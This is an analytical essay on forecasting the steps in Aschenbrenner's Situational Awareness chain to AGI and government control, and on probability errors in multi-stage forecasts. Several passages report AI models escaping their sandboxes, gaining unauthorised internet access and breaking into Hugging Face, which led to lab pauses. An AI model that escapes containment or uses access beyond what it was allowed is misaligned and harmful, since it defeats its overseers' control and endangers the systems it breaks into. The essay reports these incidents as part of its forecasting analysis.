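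| Investigators find Chinese spies in the laboratories | None | Suspected |
| A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not happened, not yet overdue |
| Laboratories merge and Congress appropriates trillions | With the project | Not happened, not yet overdue |

AFP reports that attitudes to AI have soured in Washington, partly because OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and, in July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is the closest so far to the hacking demonstration that Aschenbrenner described, though Hugging Face is a less critical target than a power grid.

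The forecast of a government project can't fail until 2028 ends, and the two months of the window that had passed by early December are very weak evidence against it. If a reader had put the chance of a project at 0.8, spread evenly over the 27 months from October 2026 to December 2028, two months without one would lower it only to 0.79. If 2027 also passed without a project, it would fall to 0.64.

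The government's response to the July incident is better evidence. On Aschenbrenner's account, a frightening demonstration should push officials towards a project, but this one led to a voluntary accord and a task force. If a reader thinks so mild a response is twice as likely when no project follows as when one does, a probability of 0.5 that a project follows falls to one third.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he says it was with Covid and the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, officials set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research after months of delay. The committee then ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began about two years after the letter. On that reading, the Super Intelligence Force could be a weak first step toward a larger project,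 as the uranium committee was. A similar delay would put the start of a project in late 2028, just inside Aschenbrenner's window.

The comparison is limited because there was no atomic-bomb industry to take over in 1939, whereas in 2026 the AI technology belonged to companies with shareholders and customers. Aschenbrenner's Boeing example is closer. Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers in partnership with the military but remained a private company, and it later used the technology for its 707 airliner. This suggests that close cooperation is more likely than state direction. His example of sudden government action is March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars, but Congress was responding to an emergency that everyone could see.

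The record also comes entirely from before AGI. A government that did not take control of the laboratories in 2026 might well do so after seeing AI do a researcher's whole job. The record therefore lowers the marginal probability of a government project by 2028 more than it lowers the conditional probability given AGI, which is the one the chain uses.

### Ranges for government control

The probability of government control depends heavily on which steps have already happened, so the table gives a range for each stage. The government counts as in control if it decides what the laboratories train, where, and for whom.

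| What has already happened | Probability of government control |
|---|---|
| AGI exists, and the deadline is the end of 2028 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| An intelligence explosion has also happened | 0.25 to 0.7 |
| The United States also has a decisive military advantage | 0.6 to 0.95 |

The first range is wide because the signs conflict. The administration opposes binding rules and the companies are richer and more independent than in 2024, but its intelligence chief now runs AI policy and officials have barely begun to consider what AGI would mean. The last range is high almost by definition. Disarming a nuclear power takes missiles, satellites and submarines that only a state operates, so it is hard to see how the United States could have such an advantage unless its government already directed much of the work. The main exceptions are a company acting alone, perhaps by hacking, and a government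 buying what it needs from private laboratories without running them.

A request to Congress for money on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or a rule moving researchers at the leading laboratories into secure government sites, would raise the first range most. Proof that China had stolen a leading model would raise it too, since Aschenbrenner thinks such a theft is fairly likely to be a major factor in the final trigger. Senators have already questioned Nvidia's chief executive over his links to a suspected Chinese spy, and Elizabeth Warren responded by demanding laws to regulate companies like his. If a stolen model also led only to hearings and new regulation, the range should fall. The force's report in February 2027 will be the first official statement of the role the administration wants the government to have.

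## What changes when the steps are correlated

Multiplying the marginal probabilities of the steps gives too low a figure for the whole chain if the earlier steps make each later one more likely. Compute growth, AGI and an intelligence explosion, for example, have causes in common, so if one happens, the others are more likely too. Readers often raise this objection to multiplied forecasts, but it doesn't apply to those that multiply conditional probabilities, where each step's probability already assumes that the earlier steps happened.

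### A fast world and a slow world

Suppose the world is either fast or slow for AI, and a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. Each of five steps has a probability of 0.95 in the fast world and 0.45 in the slow one. Within either world the steps are independent, so they are correlated only because the forecaster doesn't know which world she lives in. The marginal probability of each step is the average of the two, 0.70.

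The true joint probability is 0.40, much higher than the 0.17 from multiplying the five marginals. All five steps happen with a probability of 0.95^5, or 0.774, in the fast world and 0.45^5, or 0.018, in the slow world. The joint probability is the average of these two.

The chain rule gives the same answer, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is fast. The first step happens in 95 of 100 fast worlds and 45 of 100 slow ones, so a forecaster who sees it happen should raise her probability of the fast world from 0.50 to 95/140, or 0.68. Her probability for the second step is then 0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.45 = 0.79. The table continues the calculation to the fifth step.

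| Step | Probability of the fast world before the step | Probability of the step, given the earlier ones | Joint probability so far | Product of marginals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The error from multiplying the marginal probabilities grows with the length of the chain, even when the correlation between any two steps stays at 0.30 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). After two steps the product is too low by about a tenth, which a forecaster could reasonably ignore. After five it is too low by more than half.

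The size of the error also depends on how different the two worlds are. Each step has a marginal probability of 0.70 in every row of the next table.

| Probability of each step in the fast world | In the slow world | Joint probability of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

A weak shared cause barely changes the joint probability, so knowing that two steps have a cause in common is of little use without an estimate of how strongly it affects each one. The joint probability in this table never falls below 0.17, because the average of the fifth powers of two probabilities is never less than the fifth power of their average.

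The joint probability of 0.40 is an average of 0.77 in the fast world and 0.02 in the slow world, so the most valuable evidence is about which world this is. If the forecaster's probability of the fast world rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the joint probability rises from 0.40 to 0.55. If it stays at 0.5, raising the probability of a single step in the slow world from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.002 to the joint probability.

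### Counting the correlation once

A forecaster who multiplies 0.70, 0.79, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.93 to get 0.40 has already allowed for the correlation, because each number after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Learning that the steps share causes gives her no reason to change her answer. If she multiplied it by 2.4, the ratio of 0.40 to the 0.17 she would get by treating the steps as independent, the result would be above 0.9. That is impossible, because the joint probability can't exceed the 0.70 marginal probability of each step.

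People rarely label their probabilities as marginal or conditional, and they may not be sure themselves which they mean. One way to find out is to ask for the probability of a step both if the previous step happened and if it failed. In the example, the second step has a probability of 0.79 if the first happened and 0.49 if it did not. A forecaster who answers 0.70 to both questions is treating the steps as independent, even if she calls her numbers conditional. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a passage in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lists this confusion first among the faults of multi-stage forecasts.

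*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) shows what correct conditioning involves. It substantially raises its probabilities for very cheap, efficient chips and for expanded chip production because it assumes a world on track for transformative AGI. A critic can still argue that its 46% for chip production is too low, but the argument has to be about chips, since the estimate already accounts for correlation.

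The ranges for government control in the previous section are conditional in the same way, so they need no further adjustment for correlation.

### Causes that the 2024 steps share

The addendum to the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* comes close to describing a fast world and a slow one. Aschenbrenner expects about ten orders of magnitude of growth in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, added 1 to 1.5 a decade at its best. If ten are enough for AGI, it comes soon. If they aren't, AGI may be a long way off, because most of the talented people will already work on AI and spending can grow little faster than the economy, at about 2% a year.

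Three causes are most likely to move several steps of the chain together: returns to scale, investment and algorithmic progress.

Returns to scale are the gains in ability from each additional OOM. If they stay high, models reach a researcher's level sooner, and each success makes investors more willing to fund a larger cluster. High returns would also help an intelligence explosion, because each gain in efficiency would add more ability. They would therefore make all three technical steps more likely.

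Investment pays for the chips that train models and those that automated researchers would need for experiments, and it depends partly on investor sentiment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026 and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. A deep and lasting fall in valuations across the industry would hold back compute growth, AGI and an intelligence explosion at the same time. It might also make government control more likely, because laboratories that had run out of private money would have more reason to accept public money and its conditions.

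The effect of algorithmic progress is the easiest to quantify, because the estimates for two of the steps use the same rate, 0.4 OOM a year. That rate accounts for 1.6 of the 4.4 OOMs of compute growth expected in the four years to the end of 2027. Dividing it by the growth rate of research staff gives Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the return to research. The next table varies the rate of algorithmic progress while holding the growth of raw computation at 0.7 OOM a year and the growth of research staff at Tadepalli's value.

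| Algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) | Compute growth in four years (OOMs) | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.55 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

If raw computation stays on trend, algorithms must improve by 0.55 OOM a year for growth to reach Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs. The return to research would then be about 1.5, well above the threshold of 1. Learning that compute growth reached 5 OOMs in this way should therefore raise the probability of an explosion, unless algorithms improved faster because research staff grew faster, which would leave the return unchanged.

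The chain rule accounts for correlation without any extra adjustment if each step's probability is conditioned on all the earlier steps. For the third step, that is the probability of an explosion given both AGI and compute growth of 5 OOMs, which is somewhat higher than the probability given AGI alone.

The effect of these causes on the decisive military advantage is less clear. A fast intelligence explosion widens the leader's margin while it lasts. But rapid algorithmic progress also gives rivals more secrets to copy, and if AGI needs little computation, China would not need much to build it either. Shared causes that raise the probability of an explosion may therefore barely change the probability of a lasting lead.

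A state's decision has even less in common with the technical steps. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects officials to react to what they see, and thinks that two more leaps in ability and public attention as large as those of 2023 would make the approach of AGI obvious. He also writes that "a lot depends on when and how consensus forms". The decision also depends on who is president, what Congress will fund and how hard the companies resist, and returns to scale don't affect any of these.

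In the two-world example, a fifth step of this kind would have a probability of 0.70 in both worlds. Its probability would stay at 0.70 however many of the earlier steps had happened, so the joint probability of the chain would be 0.43 × 0.70, or 0.30. That is about halfway between the 0.17 from multiplying the marginal probabilities and the 0.40 from assuming that all five steps share a cause.

### When one step makes another less likely

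Some connections between the steps run the other way. Suppose the fifth step has a probability of 0.45 in the fast world and 0.95 in the slow one. Its marginal probability is still 0.70, so the product of marginals is still 0.17. The joint probability of all five steps is now

0.5 × (0.95^4 × 0.45 + 0.45^4 × 0.95) = 0.20

which is half the 0.40 of the original example. The conditional probability of the fifth step falls from 0.93 to 0.47, because four successes in a row have made the slow world, where that step is likely, improbable. If the fourth step is reversed as well, the joint probability is 0.13, below the product of marginals. Multiplying marginals can therefore give too high a figure as well as too low a one.

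Fast AI progress might make government control less likely, because Congress would have time to set up a project if progress were slow but might not if it were fast. Or it might make a decisive military advantage less likely, if other countries, the laboratories or the government reacted by stopping that progress. That advantage is the last step if the chain follows Aschenbrenner's schedule for The Project.

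#### Sabotage by rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would wait while a rival built a system capable of dominating it. The paper compares the result to nuclear deterrence and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A threatened state would start by spying on the project. It could then have insiders or hackers tamper with the model's weights or training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that serve the data centres or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres.

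Covert attacks would be hard to identify, since even an undisturbed training run can give disappointing results. Building data centres deep underground would protect them from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The paper predicts a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

The paper's historical examples support part of this. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant, is a real case of covert sabotage against a weapons programme. The other two examples, Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American officials' discussions of crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s, never led to attacks. Both countries built their arsenals even though their rivals had seen the danger in advance. That makes low-level sabotage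 look much more likely than an attack big enough to stop a project.

Aschenbrenner also expects rivals to attack, and lists protecting the data centres from sabotage among the tasks of The Project. He thinks government control would make the work secure and preserve the American lead, which would raise the probability of a decisive military advantage. The paper's view is that government control would lower that probability, because satellites could easily watch a desert compound, and the sight of it would alarm China into acting before it was finished. A reader who estimates the probability of that advantage given a government project has to choose between these views or average them.

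Sabotage could also help the leader. If the United States disabled a Chinese project, the American lead would grow and a decisive advantage would become more likely.

The timing of an attack determines which probability it affects. Rivals would attack because they expected someone to gain a decisive advantage, so they would attack before anyone had one. An attack that stopped a training run would therefore lower the probability of AGI or of an intelligence explosion. Suppose that, given AGI, an explosion has a probability of 0.5 if nobody interferes, a rival has a 0.4 chance of attacking, and an attack has a 0.5 chance of preventing the explosion. The probability of an explosion given AGI then falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.40. The next factor, the probability of a military advantage given an explosion, already assumes that any attack meant to prevent the explosion failed. Lowering it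 for the same attack would count that attack twice, but a later attack on weapons factories would be a fair reason to lower it.

#### Pauses by the laboratories

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the July break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. A weaker model would not have raised the second concern, so AI progress caused this delay.

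In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers voiced safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

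Anthropic's delay is longer, and the company denies that any incident caused it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and human intentions), according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Smaller internal research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

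These pauses were too short to have much effect on compute growth. If effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, a six-week pause removes about 0.13 OOM and an 11-day pause about 0.03, out of an expected total of 4.4. A pause by one laboratory delays the frontier by at most that laboratory's lead over the next one. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies paused for six weeks, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size, so the pause would matter more for the military step than for compute growth.

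Anthropic also announced a measure aimed directly at the intelligence explosion. Scripps News reports that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

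In Burtsev's example, gains multiply at most about fivefold in a year. As a rough estimate, if such a wait lengthened every three-month generation by its full duration, a 14-day wait would reduce that limit to about fourfold, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to between 2.7-fold and 2.3-fold. The real effect would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Even so, a 90-day rule that every leading laboratory followed would slow an explosion far more than any of the 2026 pauses slowed compute growth.

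Incidents may slow the technical steps in the chain if laboratories respond by pausing. On Aschenbrenner's account, they also make government control more likely by frightening officials. But if the pauses reassure officials, the same incidents could make government control less likely too.

#### Limits imposed by governments

Amodei wants some of these limits to become law. Ortutay quotes him proposing "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. UA.News reports that a few hours after his announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A government could also cap the computing power a company uses for one model.

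Such limits would hardly matter if AI progress were slow, because no developer would reach them. If progress were fast, they could stop the chain at AGI or just before the intelligence explosion. The chance that Congress passes such a law depends on the political record described in the previous section, and the main obstacle is a presidential veto. A cap that only the United States adopted would also shorten its lead over China.

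Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include reactions of this kind in their forecast. Given AGI, they expect the odds of regulation "to rise massively" and those of war to rise substantially, since a country like Russia might lash out if it saw its export markets and military power about to vanish. They give a 70% chance that regulation doesn't derail progress and a 70% chance that war doesn't. The corresponding chances are 90% for delay caused by AI (an advanced system might advise people to slow down), 90% for pandemics and 95% for economic depressions. These five probabilities multiply to 0.38 and reduce the forecast from 1.1% to 0.4%.

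The last of the five probabilities, a 95% chance that no depression delays AGI past 2043, is closer to a marginal probability than to a conditional one. They assume one depression every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance in 20 years, and a 50% chance that a depression would cause such a delay. But a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they think would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips, would probably cause a depression too. A world that has avoided such a war is therefore less likely than average to have a depression, so 95% is slightly too low. The mistake is small, because even raising that probability to 100% would increase their result only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

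## Errors in judging long chains, in both directions

A forecaster who knows the chain rule can still get the joint probability wrong by putting bad numbers into it. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than its ending alone. Critics of forecasts that multiply many probabilities warn of the opposite error, in which a forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each one a cautious probability and ends up with a product that is far too low. Many experiments support the first finding, but the evidence for the second error comes mostly from a handful of well-known forecasts.

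### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested for it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

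One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, also in 1983. Every future that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can't be more probable. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together, more than three times as high. (The averages are geometric means, which suit numbers that differ by large factors.)

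The forecasters made the same mistake, to a lesser degree, with a 30% fall in American oil consumption. They gave it a probability of 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a separate test, students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

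Nobody in Istanbul saw both statements, so no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. In that case, 0.14% is the mistaken figure, and the scenario improved the second group's judgment. The forecasters also had to choose from nine options, and the two averages differ by less than the gap between the neighbouring options of 0.1% and 0.5%. But the averages can't both be right, because the group with the more demanding description gave the higher one.

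The defence also fails for experiments in which each person judged both statements. In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller". When students were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

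Linda resembles a feminist, and people substitute resemblance for probability. A chain of forecasts seems plausible because each step seems to cause the next. Tversky and Kahneman isolated this effect with a question about a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% of students judged it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. They then gave the age to a different man in the survey, which left the probability of each fact unchanged but removed the connection between them. The share of students who made the error fell to 29%.

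Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people answer an easier question than the one they face, because it is more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A forecaster asked how likely it is that the Soviet Union invades Poland and the United States breaks off diplomatic relations first thinks about how the United States would react to an invasion. He arrives at a fairly high conditional probability and doesn't reduce it enough to allow for the chance that no invasion happens.

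*Situational Awareness* makes this mistake easy because its chapter on the intelligence explosion supposes AGI and then describes what would follow. Suppose a reader gives AGI by some date a probability of 0.3, and an explosion a probability of 0.6 given AGI. The joint probability is 0.18, but the reader has just spent a chapter thinking about the 0.6 and may conclude that an explosion is more likely than not.

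A cause can persuade even more strongly if the reader wouldn't have thought of it. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a secretive importer by likelihood. Some saw the statement that he had killed one of his employees, and others saw the same statement with a motive added, to stop the employee talking to the police. Half of those who saw the motive ranked the killing above his being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who did not. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely and isn't obvious. The discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories, one of Aschenbrenner's possible triggers for a government project, fits that description well. But a government project that follows such a discovery is less probable than a government project started for any reason.

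Detail doesn't always lower the probability, however. Aschenbrenner describes sensors, drones and interceptors as ways of overcoming a nuclear deterrent. Each additional method makes the outcome more probable if any one of them would be enough, but less probable if all of them must work. A reader therefore has to check whether a list of details means "and" or "or", which is easy to miss in a vivid description.

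A chain of likely steps can also seem more probable than it is because its success is easier to picture than its failure. A plan succeeds in one way, through a series of likely steps, but it can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. A plan with five steps, each 90% likely to succeed once the earlier ones have, fails 41% of the time, but a reader who tries to picture that failure finds five different stories, each of which seems improbable.

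Tversky and Kahneman object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probability, but they accept that scenarios can show an outcome is feasible and bring neglected possibilities to mind. They also found that people can sometimes correct themselves. In one test, 63% of students preferred to bet on a sequence of six die rolls over a five-roll sequence contained in it, although the shorter sequence must turn up whenever the longer one does. When another group of students saw the arguments for both sides of a similar bet, 76% picked the right one. The same kind of explanation did much less to change people's minds about Linda. Gambling probably helps because it makes people count cases. A reader of the 2024 essay can do the same by imagining 100 futures, counting those with a government project, and then counting how many of those also have the other four steps, a number that can't exceed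 the first.

### Cautious numbers and long lists of stages

In August 2015, Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, as Grindley recounts in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He put Trump's chance of surviving each stage at about 50%, and six factors of 0.5 multiply to 0.016, or roughly 2%.

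Trump won the nomination. In May 2016 Silver wrote that he and his colleagues had made a big mistake and had not merely been unlucky. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he admitted that the early odds hadn't come from a statistical model. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". These estimates are closer than they look, because raising each stage's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 gives 12%. That is close to Silver's estimate in early January 2016, before anyone had voted, which Morris (2016) puts at 12 to 13%.

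The win is about six times as probable under a 12% estimate as under a 2% estimate, so it is evidence for the higher figure. But any event that happens favours whichever forecaster gave it the highest probability, and one nomination can't show that a method is biased.

Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that the method itself was at fault and called the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In a reply titled *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's three-part analysis.

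The first part is using marginal probabilities where conditional ones belong. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's even chances for each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%. Yudkowsky suggests that the markets' figure reflected something like an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and then a 90% chance of winning at the convention. He thinks Silver had pictured the candidate of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than one who had already been beating his rivals for months.

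Knowing about the problem may not fix it. Yudkowsky says that people revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Bettors also knew Trump's margins of victory and who was still running against him, which Silver's question did not specify, so a failure to condition explains only part of the gap between 25% and 75%.

A chain can also include stages that aren't necessary, because another route leads to the same outcome. For example, Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs of effective compute combines 3 from raw computation with 2 from algorithms. On the trends described earlier, raw computation has about a 17% chance of adding 3 OOMs in the four years to the end of 2027, and algorithms have about a 28% chance of adding 2. A forecaster who treats both as necessary and independent gets about 5%. But a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in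 the other, so the chance that the total reaches 5 OOMs is about 20%.

The third part is people's reluctance to give high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 0.8 can't give more than 11% to anything split into ten stages, or more than about 1% to anything split into twenty. This holds even for events that have already happened. People who have read about overconfidence may be the most vulnerable, because they have learned that events given a 90% chance often happen less than 90% of the time. Yudkowsky adds that a skeptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages. He concludes that forecasters should abandon the method.

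### The replies of Kaufman and Byrnes

Yudkowsky's other example was one of Kaufman's own forecasts, which gave Kaufman a personal reason to answer. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Yudkowsky called the forecast "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he saw only one main route to revival. He gave the alternative, thawing and reviving the body directly, a chance of less than 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect the body from ice are toxic. He wanted cryonics to work, and he had fixed the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model, so he wasn't a motivated skeptic. But he conceded that his first version had included so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance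 of failure. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine oneself in a world where several uncertain things have already happened, and he took this as a reason to trust such forecasts less.

He also gives a simple test for estimates that stay too close to 50%. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a war, and also 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China. These estimates are consistent only if the country would never fight one of the two without the other. Otherwise the chance of a war is above 50%. A forecaster who gives about 50% to everything will therefore contradict herself as soon as she divides an event into parts, and she can find the contradiction by checking whether the parts add or multiply back to the whole.

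Kaufman's positive evidence comes from companies, which estimate how many visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares that get through each stage of a sale. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison supports dividing a forecast into steps when there is data about each step. A shop may have thousands of visitors at every stage, but nobody has a similar record for intelligence explosions. Yudkowsky gave two examples for his general claim against the method, Silver's forecast and cryonics. Only Silver's forecast has turned out wrong, since nobody yet knows whether cryonics will work. In 2023, after other people had suggested a few more cases, Kaufman still thought it had been premature to call the method a fallacy.

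Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the use of the chain rule to multiply probabilities across stages. He jokingly calls the belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". In his view, people get numbers that are too low by treating optional stages as required and by failing to condition properly on earlier stages. He thinks many people remember the name of the fallacy but forget what the mistake was.

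Byrnes also points out that a success can make the next one less likely. Imagine a team that has fixed three problems in its AI system, noticing each one only after it appeared. If a fourth problem has to be prevented because its first appearance would be a disaster, this record lowers the chance that the team will deal with it. An observer who concluded from the three fixes that the team is good at solving problems might raise that chance instead. Conditioning on earlier steps therefore means asking how they would have happened as well as assuming that they did.

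### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The most thorough attempt to apply the method to AI is a 2023 forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at less than 1%. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest defined AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and list ten steps that have to happen by 2043 for it to arrive.

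| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Joint probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
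| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.4% |

Online critics made versions of all three of Yudkowsky's complaints. They accept that the multiplication is correct, and most of them object to the steps. One compares the forecast to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2, but the product is 1 in 32. For AI, much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Some of this criticism is mistaken, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for algorithms far more efficient than the brain when they estimated the cost of running AGI. But their usual defence, that every number is conditional, doesn't answer it,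 because conditional probabilities account for correlations between steps but not for steps that aren't needed.

Another critic argues that the factors for the last five steps should all be close to 1. If the first five steps have only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the rare futures where they do happen, they probably happen shortly before the deadline. A war or a depression would have little time left to interfere, and an earlier one evidently didn't prevent the first five. Setting the last five factors close to 1 would raise the forecast only to 1.1%, so most of the disagreement has to be about the first five.

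Another objection is that the list counts only surprises that would hinder AI progress. A war over Taiwan has its own step because it might stop progress, but it might also lead a government to spend heavily on AI. When one of the two forecasters asked, the critic guessed a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

The deepest disagreement is about what conditioning on the earlier steps involves. Critics say that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, very useful AI must already exist in 2030 and 2035, and would help to design chips and build factories. The forecasters agree that progress would be gradual, and say they accounted for expensive or uneven forms of AGI along the way. They don't assume that transformative AGI speeds up the building of the factories it needs, since it wouldn't exist until they were finished. They also expect less from partial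 automation than their critics do. They argue that if AI did half of the work at a company with 400 employees, the company would have the equivalent of 800, which they don't consider path-breaking, and that chips would still be scarce even if labour were free. This part of the disagreement is therefore about the bottleneck in compute for experiments, which the rules of probability can't settle.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether their framework is a trick, and answer in part that the same approach gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. Ten equal factors would each need to be about 0.58 to multiply to 0.4%, and about 0.91 to multiply to 41%. The method therefore doesn't always produce a tiny probability, and the forecasters gave high probabilities when they allowed more time.

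They also describe the opposite trick, in which someone who wants a high number lists many routes to an outcome and calculates the chance that at least one works. They show that listing 20 routes to AGI instead of 2 would raise the probability to 91%. If the routes were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of only about 11% to produce that figure, while two such routes would give 21%. The extra routes raise the probability this much only if they are independent. Twenty versions of "a laboratory scales up its models" all fail together if scaling stops working, so they should count as one or two. A long list of routes, like a long list of stages, therefore needs to be checked for whether each item adds something the others leave out.

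The product is also very sensitive to modest changes in the ten probabilities. If each step were half as likely to fail (the 60% becoming 80%, the 16% becoming 58%, and so on), the product would be 12%, thirty times higher. One of the forecasters defends the small product by saying that their numbers, which range from 16% to 95%, express uncertainty, and that people who expect AGI soon are the confident ones. But multiplying ten such numbers implies near-certainty that the sequence will fail, which conflicts with feeling unsure about the outcome.

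### The ten steps in December 2026

Three and a half years of evidence affects some of the steps much more than others. The algorithms step looks more likely. AI systems can now do software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and one of the forecasters had already said that estimates above 60% were completely reasonable. The cost step also looks too pessimistic. As the paper describes it, this step requires the cost of computation to fall by at least five orders of magnitude. The cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA has been falling about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. At that rate, a fall of five orders of magnitude would take ten years, half the time available. The trend may not last that long, though, and a science test is a much lower bar than doing any job.

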